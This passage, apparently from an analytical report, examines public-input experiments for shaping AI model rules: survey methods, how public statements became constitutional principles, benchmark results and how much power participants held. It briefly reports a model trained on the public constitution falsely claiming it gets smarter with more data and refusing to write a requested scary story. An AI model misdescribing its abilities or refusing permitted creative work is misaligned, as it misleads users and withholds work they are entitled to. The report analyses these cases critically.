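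Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than weighted voting by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They were much less likely to think that the distribution of power could produce unexpected outcomes when power was equal, a difference of 0.97 points. They were most likely to find the voting method a meaningful way to include their voice when quadratic voting was combined with equal power. Sharma and colleagues recommend considering this combination for decisions about AI that depend on values.

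The evidence for equal power is stronger than the evidence for quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues' earlier grant report lists 13 statements about the vote, and participants also rated ten aspects of democracy. With 23 outcomes, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the voting method made no difference. The fairness result has a p-value of 0.037, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 3.7% of the time if the method didn't matter. A standard correction for 23 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.002, which the result for unexpected outcomes easily meets but the fairness result doesn't.

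Some other results are hard to interpret. The journal article says that people found the process more decisive when power was equal, but the coefficient is negative, which would normally mean less decisive. The text also seems to conflict with the coefficient for quadratic voting and maintaining order. The team may have reverse-coded these answers without saying so.

In a related experiment, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025, *Aligning AI with Public Values*) tested the same rules with 114 US internet users, who voted on how a model should interpret a video of a presidential debate. Quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality, as it seemed to in the image experiment. It also strengthened their sense of liberal democracy, which it had weakened in the image experiment. Both studies were small, so this reversal may just be noise.

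The published averages combine the favored fifth of participants with everyone else, so neither group's ratings can be studied separately. Each unequal condition in the image experiment had 43 participants, so only eight or nine would have been in the favored group. If they liked the arrangement and the rest resented it, the average would not show the disagreement. The views of the rest are the most relevant to legitimacy because the rules gave them less say.

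### When people lose

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. The idea applies to rules for a chatbot as it does to elections, where a country has a serious problem if supporters of the defeated party refuse to recognise the winner.

According to OpenAI, a small group in every Collective Dialogues session rejected any restriction on an assistant's answers. The finished policies contain restrictions, so this group lost on a matter of principle. Their views of the process would be more informative than the average rating.

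The average trust rating doesn't show whether people who opposed a policy trusted the process. Suppose 75% of the people in a session support a policy and 75% trust the process. They might be the same people, so that no opponent trusts the process, or every opponent might trust it, along with two-thirds of the supporters. A small group also has little effect on the average. If the people who rejected every restriction made up 5% of a session, they could lower the trust rating by no more than 5 points. Konya and colleagues asked the final voters about both support and trust, so comparing the two answers would have given at least a rough measure of losers' consent.

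In a more recent experiment, *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 people on Prolific to consider proposals on the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favor domestic workers. To study people on the losing side directly, they had every participant encounter decisions that went against their stated preferences.

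The researchers randomly varied whether participants took part in a 45-minute voice interview with an AI, and whether they explored a visualization of other people's views. The visualization placed each interviewee on a chart by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal, and how relevant their experiences were to it. Participants had to open three profiles from different parts of the range. Each profile described the person's life and included clips of them talking. On a final page, participants read the majority's decision and were asked for their reactions.

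People who used the visualization rated the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust and said they understood others better. They also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect. Because Fulay and colleagues had a comparison group, their results make it more plausible that reading other people's values increased respect in the moral graph experiment. But the visualization didn't consistently make people more curious about those they disagreed with or more willing to engage with them. Seeing the full range of opinion sometimes drew attention to how divided people were.

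Fulay and colleagues found that the visualization made decisions seem more legitimate to people who disagreed with them, although it didn't give those people any more votes. This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain an unpopular rule, but it also shows a weakness in using ratings as evidence of legitimacy. An organiser could use such a tool to help people on the losing side understand a fair decision, or to make an unfair one easier to accept, and the survey scores might rise just as much in both cases.

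Participants in the minority also had little at stake. Someone who opposed a higher minimum wage read on a web page that the majority disagreed, but nobody's wages changed, so the result was much easier to accept than one that would affect their job.

### Paid answers, polite answers and early answers

Participants in all these studies were paid, from Prolific's hourly rates to a $40 gift card for the Inclusive.AI experiment. They may feel they owe the researchers a kind rating, or worry that complaints could affect their payment. But payment also brings in people who don't care much about AI and wouldn't have volunteered. An unpaid session would attract enthusiasts, whose ratings could easily be higher. Payment is therefore a reason to discount the scores somewhat, but removing it wouldn't have made them more trustworthy.

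Many people also tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which researchers call acquiescence. The usual remedy is to word some statements negatively, such as "I doubt that the team will use my contributions properly", so that a satisfied participant has to disagree. Collective Dialogues and Inclusive.AI used only positive statements about trust and the use of contributions. Even a few percentage points of acquiescence would matter for a figure such as 75%.

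Inclusive.AI participants gave high ratings overall on a set of measures borrowed from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates how democratic countries are. One of these measures was judicial constraints on the executive, although the vote about DALL·E involved no executive or judges. Participants who rated that measure highly were probably expressing general goodwill towards the experiment.

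But participants noticed when the rules favored some people and were willing to say so. Their agreement with one critical statement, that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes, differed by almost a full point between the equal and unequal conditions.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, distorts comparisons less than single percentages. If it adds 10 points to the scores of both voting methods, the difference between them stays the same. Inclusive.AI's randomized comparison is therefore more informative than its overall satisfaction scores. The moral graph's advantage over Polis is less certain, because a friendly chatbot may make people more inclined to rate the process politely.

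The most serious limit is that everyone gave their ratings before the results had affected anybody. In its report, the Meaning Alignment Institute said it was thrilled with the survey but noted that participants were judging only the process and hadn't used a model trained on a moral graph. It warned that satisfaction "is likely to go down" once the graphs have real-world consequences that some people dislike.

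For example, a father who values discipline may be happy for the graph to rank curiosity above it, but less happy when ChatGPT tells him to find out what interests his son instead of taking away the computer. His earlier rating was honest, but he gave it without knowing what advice the ranking would lead to. To find out whether he still accepts the result, the institute would have to train the model, let him use it and ask him again.

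Many participants also seem to have expected their answers to change a real product. "I'm happy to help improve ChatGPT," one wrote in the moral graph survey. Both Republicans and Democrats thought their contributions would probably be used in a wiser version of it. The institute was especially proud of this result because it believed that voters in ordinary elections don't expect their votes to matter. But the ratings only measure what participants expected to happen to their input, which may differ from what actually happened.

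## What happened to the input afterwards

Collective Constitutional AI is the only one of the three main pilots that trained a model as part of the experiment. Moderation cut the public's 1,127 statements to 275, and the researchers turned the most widely supported ones into the 75 principles used to train the Public model. Staff at Anthropic and CIP decided what to keep and how to word it, and some of the principles differ noticeably from the statements people had voted for.

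### From submissions to principles

CIP's moderators set their criteria in advance, based on existing guidelines for Polis, and removed about three-quarters of the submissions. Where they could, they repaired statements instead of deleting them, for example by expanding "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. Removing duplicates and nonsense lost little information, but the moderators also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity" and a statement that the AI should keep up with current events.

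Huang and colleagues had a good reason to leave these statements out of the training, because training on a constitution can't give a model a way to call the police or read today's news. But the web page had asked participants for rules for a chatbot, and it was reasonable to want a rule about whether a chatbot should report a user who is planning a crime. The company would have to carry out that rule, and the researchers describe no way of passing such requests on to anyone at Anthropic who could have acted on them.

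Two people from CIP and two from Anthropic handled the next stage. They stopped at 95 ideas to match Anthropic's constitution, because they weren't changing the training algorithm and worried that it might fail on a constitution of a very different length or density. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it meant that a document written by Anthropic's staff determined how much of the public's input was used. They mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using the popular ones more often in training.

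In the version they used, a statement's popularity no longer mattered once it was included. The grader model worked from one randomly chosen principle at a time, so each principle had roughly the same influence. "Choose the response that is more convenient" and a principle asking for the response with the least jealousy towards humans each had about as much influence as the principle on accessibility for people with disabilities.

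Merging similar statements removed another sign of what people cared about. The 13 statements on accuracy and honesty became eight, and the ten on objectivity became four. The researchers didn't want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it independently. That concern is fair, but the repetition also showed that the idea mattered to those people. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". The two constitutions therefore differed in how much emphasis an idea could get, as well as in which ideas they contained.

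Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between two responses. They tried to change as little as possible, but the template altered some meanings.

| A statement people voted on | The principle it became, alone or merged |
|---|---|
| "The AI should never provide misinformation" | "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation" |
| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | Choose the response "most oriented towards the good" |
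| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately" | Choose the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" |

A response that repeats a false medical claim in good faith breaks the original rule about misinformation, but arguably not the reworded one, which is about intent. The statement about using AI only for good limits what people may do with the technology, while the principle covers only the content of a reply.

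The words "never" and "always" were harder to keep, because a grader comparing two responses that both contain a lie can only pick the one with the smaller lie.

Several people sorted and merged the statements independently and then settled their disagreements, which protects against one person's quirks. They also published a list of the merged statements, so outsiders can find changes like these. At least one entry in the list is wrong. The principle on accepting people of all races, ages and religions appears with statements about asking users for clarification, so readers can't see what participants originally wrote about diversity.

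### Anthropic's ideas in the public constitution

The researchers' 21 example statements stayed in the vote alongside the public's. At least nine of them ended up in the resulting constitution, either alone or merged with similar submissions. Five of the nine were among the seven that the researchers had based on Anthropic's principles. One, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive," has the same wording as in Anthropic's constitution.

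Huang and colleagues think the examples are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the constitution's 75 principles (12%) came from the examples. Participants did vote for these nine, and someone might have submitted the same ideas anyway. Readers can't tell from the final list whether anyone did, because the moderators deleted duplicates, which would have included any submission that repeated an example. For three of the nine (on threats, on torture and slavery, and on human rights), the list of merged statements has no similar submission from the public.

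The researchers estimated that the public constitution and Anthropic's own overlap by about 50% in their concepts. To get this rough figure, they gave each principle a label of one or two words, looked for matches and discussed the borderline cases. Some of the overlap consists of ideas that Anthropic had itself supplied to the public process. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives two examples of public principles that resemble the company's own. One of them, on human rights to freedom and equality, began as an example statement adapted from the company's constitution.

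The public's contribution is clearer where the two constitutions differ. The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it mostly describes behaviour to aim for, while Anthropic's mostly describes behaviour to avoid. The public constitution has no equivalent of the four principles in Anthropic's about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, or of the three against giving medical, legal or financial advice, although participants could vote on an example statement about each subject.

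### How the two models scored

The Public and Standard models shared an underlying model, helpfulness data, training settings and random seeds, so any consistent difference between them should come from the constitutions. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product of the time, to check that their training had worked normally.

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
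|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

On knowledge and mathematics, the two models were practically identical, so training on the public's principles didn't make the model less capable.

The most favorable result came from BBQ, a test of social bias whose questions leave out information needed to answer them. For example, a question might describe a disabled person and a non-disabled person and ask which was rude, without giving any clue. A model that keeps picking the stereotypical answer gets a high bias score. The Public model had lower bias than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, and lower bias than Claude Instant on six. The improvement over the Standard model was comparatively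 large for disability.

Nine out of nine is a consistent result, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. They didn't measure how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ with different random seeds, so it's hard to know how much of the gap would reappear in a second run.

For the Elo scores, paid raters chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo is a rating system from chess that converts win rates into points. The models were about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the Standard model was 22 points ahead, which Huang and colleagues describe as only just statistically significant. A gap of that size means winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's text and its table of scores disagree about whether this rating is for harmlessness or harmfulness. Harmlessness seems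 more likely, since a higher Elo score means that raters preferred the model more often.)

In a December 2023 summary for policymakers, Anthropic reported that people found the models equally helpful and harmless. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but it leaves out the one significant difference the raters found, which favored Anthropic's constitution.

The most surprising result came from OpinionQA, which compares the distribution of a model's answers to public opinion survey questions with those of different political groups. The Public model matched every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the Standard model did, so the model trained on the public's principles was slightly less like the public in its opinions. The researchers attribute this to the Public model declining to answer more often, probably because of its principles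 about impartiality, whereas survey respondents rarely decline.

A worse score on OpinionQA is not necessarily a failure. Someone can hold strong views on gun control and still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument. If most participants felt that way, a model that did what they asked would score worse.

### Why the scores don't measure adherence

Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They hoped to produce a model whose behaviour was consistent with the public's preferences, but left measuring that consistency to future work.

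None of the tests refers to the public's principles, so the results can't show whether the model follows them. A constitution on an unrelated subject might also have left the mathematics score unchanged. BBQ is more relevant, since participants asked for an unbiased AI. But many of their statements on the subject were about giving both sides of political questions and sticking to facts, while BBQ measures stereotypes about social groups, so a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

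The training prompts may also have limited the effect of many of the principles. The team trained both models on the same prompts, which it had designed to draw out harmful responses. If a user asks how to hurt somebody, two candidate replies may differ a lot in how dangerous they are but hardly at all in how creative or accessible they are. The researchers acknowledge that prompts suited to the public constitution might have worked better.

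Two of the researchers looked for signs of adherence in individual conversations by writing prompts intended to bring out differences between the constitutions and comparing the models' replies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the Public model answered yes and the Standard model changed the subject. These replies fit a constitution that favors facts and positive action. But a handful of published replies to prompts chosen to show differences can't show how often those differences occur.

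Some of the examples are also less convincing on a closer reading. The researchers asked the Public model whether it agreed with one of its own principles, which favors the response least likely to give information without high confidence in its validity. They count the reply as agreement because it begins by endorsing accuracy. But its next sentence says that withholding or qualifying information because of lower confidence could limit transparency, which is close to rejecting the principle. Even a model that fully agreed with a rule when asked might break it in an ordinary conversation.

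In another example, a user asks whether the model can learn new things. The Public model replies "Absolutely!" and says it gets smarter with more data, while the Standard model says it can't learn from new experiences. The researchers trace the difference to a public principle that favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants who supported it probably wanted an AI that actually improves. A constitution can't give a model that ability, just as it can't make a model report crimes, but the moderators let this request through, and it became an instruction to sound as if it learns. The reply arguably puts that principle ahead of the ones about honesty.

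The principle of choosing the least scary response seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. People who voted for an AI that isn't scary may have meant that it shouldn't be menacing, and might be annoyed that it refuses to write scary stories.

The researchers could have tested this directly by showing people both models' replies to a varied set of ordinary prompts, without saying which model wrote which, and asking which reply better fit each of the 75 principles. If people chose the Public model's replies clearly more often, that would be evidence that it followed its constitution. To learn whether it did what the public wanted, the researchers would also have needed to show the replies to the original participants, some of whom might have disliked the results of their own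 rules.

### The moral graph and the grant policies

Klingefjord and colleagues finished the moral graph without training a model on it, but Klingefjord later raised money for a project to do so. In *Wise AI*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. Donors gave $5,550, including $5,000 from Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the moral graph paper and an adviser to the project.

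The two-sentence final report on the grant says that the project had received its funding from other sources and directs readers to the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter. It does not name a finished model or give any results.

Even a successful project might not have shown how the participants' input could affect a model. Klingefjord proposed to generate synthetic training data based on the team's theory of how people learn values, then have crowd workers evaluate the model. That would test whether the theory produces a wiser chatbot, but not whether 500 Americans' judgments about 85 values had changed a model's behaviour, a change many of them had apparently expected.

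The other grant teams' policies didn't get as far as a training plan. In its January 2024 account of the programme, OpenAI reported no decision to adopt any team's policy, including the three from Collective Dialogues. It announced instead that it would form a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in OpenAI's models, and to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. OpenAI was therefore interested mainly in the methods, as it had told applicants from the start.

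### One principle in Claude's constitution

In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added to Claude's constitution a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. This is the clearest case of public input from any of the pilots reaching a commercial product.

The change was also small. Anthropic reported adding one principle, while the public constitution had 75. In the original submissions, people had asked for an AI that is accessible to people with disabilities and understands them, which overlaps with respect for their rights but isn't the same. These statements came from three people, or fewer if someone wrote more than one, and led to a change in a product with many users. Anthropic announced no addition in the model card based on the public's emphasis on objectivity, which Huang and colleagues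 consider one of the greatest differences between the constitutions.

Anthropic had its own good reasons for picking the disability principle. The company's constitution had no specific focus on accessibility, and the Public model had done comparatively well on disability bias. Participants had given the principle enough support to enter the public constitution, but nobody asked them which single principle they would most like to see in Claude.

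The principle's later history is harder to follow. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles to help Claude deal with new situations, whereas earlier versions listed standalone rules. The pilot was built for the older format, and in the new one respect for disabled people might appear as one consideration among many, with nothing to mark it as the public's idea. A future exercise would probably have to ask people about reasons and difficult cases as well as rules.

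### OpenAI's August 2025 exercise

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input to the Spec and had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August it published a larger attempt to connect public opinion to actual changes. Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote the account of the grant programme, was a core contributor.

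OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Ranking specific responses avoids one weakness of the Anthropic pilot, in which people proposed abstract rules without seeing how a model might apply them.

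To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not public approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI warns that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected its rankings. It might have ranked the responses much the same way without reading the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank them with no Spec, or with a very different one. If agreement fell only to 78%, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

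Such a figure also depends on how researchers calculate it. When OpenAI's researchers later scored responses using criteria from the same participants, individuals chose the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. This test used different responses, so its results can't be compared directly with the 80%, but they show how much better a method can look when individual disagreements average out.

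OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted a change to the Spec and tested whether it would bring the model's rankings closer to people's. In the second method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed. For example, participants would value a model that recognises indirect signs of suicidal intent.

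Staff then reviewed the proposals, considering the public's preferences alongside safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the survey couldn't reveal. OpenAI had also decided it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same three outcomes.

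| Subject | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted | Clarifies that the model may write it whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Could allow individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

OpenAI adopted at least one change, declined at least one and deferred at least one. The totals may be higher, because OwnYourAI calls the political wording "one of the adopted changes", and OpenAI says only that two areas stood out among the proposals it didn't adopt.

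The adopted change was a clarification, which OpenAI defines as a case where people wanted something the Spec's principles already supported but its wording left unclear. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text explains what that covers and keeps the ban on exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. Many participants wanted the model to go further and tailor political content, but OpenAI refused. A large share of participants agreed with the company's existing plan on erotica, but OpenAI still deferred that change.

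OpenAI has a serious reason for refusing tailored political content, which is the danger of producing millions of different messages, each aimed at one voter's fears. The survey never asked about that danger, and a participant who sees a single campaign message written for young parents might reasonably find it harmless. Participants also judged responses about erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would be reckless to treat a survey's results as instructions when it omits a risk this large.

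But the same argument could justify setting aside almost any result, because no survey covers every consequence. The people who decided whether an omission mattered also worked for OpenAI, whose rules were under discussion. OpenAI could have gone back to participants, explained the risk of mass targeting and asked whether they still wanted tailored content. If most had changed their minds, its decision would have had much stronger public support. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check even the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also says that an update process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

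In a second use of the study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants had written and rated, in *CoVal*. One criterion was that an answer about universal basic income should cite real trials. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers used it to score responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models and found differences between them.

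This is close to the test that Collective Constitutional AI lacked, because it compares a model's replies with what members of the public said they wanted in that situation. OpenAI hasn't accepted the criteria as rules, though. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's, and that a higher score isn't always better. The shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, so it often reflects the dominant views among participants. When someone added a criterion, only that person rated it, so an unusual but valuable idea had no chance to win other people's support.

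### The October 2026 Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. The company treats faithfulness to human intent as the basis for the other four, which are honesty and transparency, care, support for human agency, and minimising harm. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the models' growing abilities and their need for good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. It doesn't cite public input as a reason. The earlier studies may still have influenced the text, but readers can't use the stated reasons to trace any of the five values to something participants said.

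The update does give people a role as users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. A user who dislikes the model's tone can therefore ask for a different one and may well get it. The pilots, however, had asked for the public's view of the rules that apply to everyone.

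## What none of the metrics covered

Klingefjord and colleagues name two parts of legitimacy that they did not try to measure. They didn't ask anyone whether the organisers had consulted an appropriate group, although that belief is part of input legitimacy as they define it. They collected opinions only about the moral graph, but write that full output legitimacy would depend on what people think of models aligned with the graph and on how those models affect society.

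One extra survey question would have nominally filled the first gap, but participants are the wrong people to rely on because the organisers picked them. A better test would be to describe the sample (500 Americans, matched on age, sex and party) to people outside it and ask them whether that was the right group to decide how a chatbot talks to a girl considering an abortion.

None of the three main pilots surveyed outsiders in this way. Collective Dialogues came closest, since its final voters hadn't helped to write the policy, but they were still rating a process they had just taken part in. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that regulators should treat legitimacy as a goal separate from alignment, and ties it to whether "a governed public recognizes power as justified". Its main example is social media, which provoked a political backlash even though people found it useful.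 By this definition, legitimacy depends on the opinions of everyone who lives with a chatbot's rules, most of whom have probably never heard of any pilot.

### How much power participants had

None of the pilots' figures measures participants' power over the developer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for this, the Democracy Levels, based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A Democracy Level depends on how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process, so an organisation can be at different levels for different decisions.

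| Level | Who decides | The Anthropic pilot at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | Anthropic's staff write Claude's constitution |
| 1 | The company, after hearing the public's recommendations | The public votes on statements, and staff decide what to do with them |
| 2 | The public, unless the company amends or vetoes the result under rules set in advance | Before the vote, Anthropic fixes its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting statements |
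| 3 | The public, with no company veto unless the result is infeasible | Anthropic commits to adopting the result |
| 4 | As at level 3, and certain conditions trigger a vote automatically | Each new version of Claude triggers a public vote |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how votes take place | A public body can call a vote, change the method or add a subject |

Ovadya and colleagues themselves apply levels 0 to 3 to the pilot, and the last two rows extend their example. They say the pilot was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1, because the public's principles informed a model's development but did not bind anyone.

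CIP's moderators set their criteria in advance, which is one part of level 2. But Anthropic did not announce beforehand how it would decide which public principles would go into Claude. It picked one principle afterwards, and participants had no way to tell whether it had good reasons for leaving out the others.

A higher level isn't always better. At level 3, Anthropic might have had to train Claude on the whole public constitution, including the principle that apparently led the Public model to claim that it gets smarter with more data. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a weak process can bind an organisation to a bad decision, so they pair the levels with 13 dimensions of quality, such as whether participants were well informed and whether outsiders can verify what happened. A process can have a high level but fall short on quality. The Oversight Board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, is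 at level 4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its design does not make it representative of the public.

A developer that keeps its veto can still promise to explain its refusals. An outsider could then record whether the developer adopted, changed or refused each principle the public chose, and whether it gave a reason. Anthropic would score higher than 1 in 75, because the researchers estimated that about half of the ideas in the two constitutions already overlapped. OpenAI's 2025 exercise would do fairly well on explanations, although the company kept the final say. People seem to want such explanations. One participant in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass".

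### Who chose the questions

The organisers also decided what to ask the public. OpenAI's call listed eight questions, on subjects such as emotional support, personalisation and whether a model may identify people in pictures. Teams could write their own, but the grants covered only questions about how models behave. OpenAI's reason was that researchers can test a policy on behaviour by comparing a modified model with the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also cover other subjects, including AI's economic impact and how its benefits are distributed.

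The same call said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but none of the eight questions was about deployment. Participants could help decide when ChatGPT should offer emotional support, but not whether OpenAI should release a model that many people might become emotionally dependent on.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to the public is stronger when the decision burdens third parties, when people can't easily avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the expense. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and major changes to models people depend on. By these criteria, the pilots left out some of the decisions where the public has the strongest claim to a say.

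Organisers could measure control of the agenda by asking a sample of people which decisions about AI they would most like to influence, then reporting the share of answers the process could address. If 40% of people named job losses and the process covered only chatbot replies, readers would know that a high approval rating applied to a subject many people hadn't chosen.

One of OpenAI's grant teams, Recursive Public, did let participants set priorities. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes how the team collected the public's priorities for AI policy on Polis and then held a further round of deliberation on one of them. A language model summarised and grouped the arguments, so it probably influenced the agenda too.

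### People affected in other countries

All three main pilots consulted only Americans, although people in other countries also use ChatGPT and Claude. Klingefjord and colleagues give the cost of a wider sample as their reason, and say they don't yet know how well their method works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) gives a reason to consult Nigerian users even if an American AI constitution would suit them perfectly well. If the only reason to consult people is to improve AI, a company can stop whenever its own experts do better. On a relational view, it also matters how decision-makers treat the people affected, and treating them as equals involves listening to them.

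Wielinga and Buijsman support this view with two arguments. The first draws on studies of courts and other authorities, which found that people are more satisfied with an outcome, even an unfavorable one, when the process seems fair. Voice, the chance to be heard, and benevolence, a visible willingness to consider people's needs, both contribute to this. The second argument comes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defines domination as a situation in which others can determine the conditions of your actions and you have no comparable influence over them. Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to search engines, social media feeds and the algorithms governments use to detect benefit fraud. A chatbot fits the definition less well if people can ignore it or switch to another, and better if an employer or a public office requires them to use it.

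Both arguments require that affected groups, especially those already oppressed, be represented and that their views carry real weight. A sample made up only of Americans meets neither requirement for Nigerian users.

Wielinga and Buijsman also warn that inclusion can become exploitation. People affected by a system might join a committee to assess it and end up mainly helping its owners introduce it more smoothly. Paying participants makes this less likely but doesn't show that anyone took them seriously. Organisers could check by telling participants what happened to their proposals and then asking them whether the developer had properly considered the proposals.

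To measure geographic coverage, Anthropic could have polled samples in other countries on the 75 public principles and counted how many passed the original cut-off in each country. If 70 passed in Germany and 40 in Nigeria, the constitution would summarize German opinion well but Nigerian opinion poorly. International consultation was feasible at the time. Meta held its second Community Forum in October 2023 with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who considered how chatbots should interact with people, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

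### Whether opinions last

OpenAI gave no figures for its finding that public opinion could change from day to day, so the finding is hard to interpret. If a team surveyed a different 250 people each day, support could differ by almost 9 points between two days without anybody changing their mind. If the team surveyed the same people again, a change of that size would be much stronger evidence that opinions had changed.

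Asking the same people twice would show whether their opinions are stable. Suppose 780 of 1,000 people support a policy in May and 780 support it in June. The same totals could result if 100 supporters turned against the policy and 100 opponents came to support it, which would mean a fifth of the sample changed sides in a month. The policy would still have a majority, but it would be hard to say that the vote reflected people's settled views.

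This test would be especially useful for the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues think values are closer to what people care about than preferences or slogans are, which suggests that values should change more slowly. The team could have interviewed 100 participants again a month later and checked whether their new cards expressed the same values. GPT-4 might produce a different card just because it asked different questions, so the team would also need to reinterview a separate group of 100 participants after a day or two. Any extra change over the month would then be more likely to come from the participants.

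OpenAI concluded that a process should try to capture people's more fundamental values, and should recur often enough to detect real changes in their views. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, describes a continuous loop in which public input leads to shared norms, the norms lead to tests of models and changes in their behaviour, and the public then gives its views again. Repeating a survey shows how the totals change, but it can't show how many individuals changed their minds unless some people take part more than once.

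### What participants understood

People may also change their minds because they have learned something. Konya and colleagues gave participants background material and recorded some changes in opinion, but report no test of what participants learned.

A short factual quiz before and after the session would have helped. In its pilot, Anthropic could have asked participants whether a chatbot learns from its mistakes in conversation, and whether a written principle can give it that ability. Participants who wrongly answered yes might have supported the principle about learning because of that misunderstanding, and Anthropic could have explained the facts and asked them again.

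Meta's 2023 forum did measure knowledge. Participants put questions to panels of competing experts, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the forum (2024) covers knowledge gains as well as changes in opinion. The lab also surveyed control groups, who rated the same proposals before and after the event but didn't deliberate. It could then use a method called difference in differences. If support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation is 7 points. The other 5 might come from the news, or from answering the same questions twice.

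The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups again in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law does not deal with generative AI, so the poll is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about how chatbots should behave.

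The groups were also fairly small, so on a yes-or-no question the participants and the control group would have to differ by about 9 percentage points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, for the gap to stand out clearly from chance. A control group can show that deliberation changed people's opinions, but showing that the new opinions are better informed requires a test of knowledge.

### Ways to challenge the result

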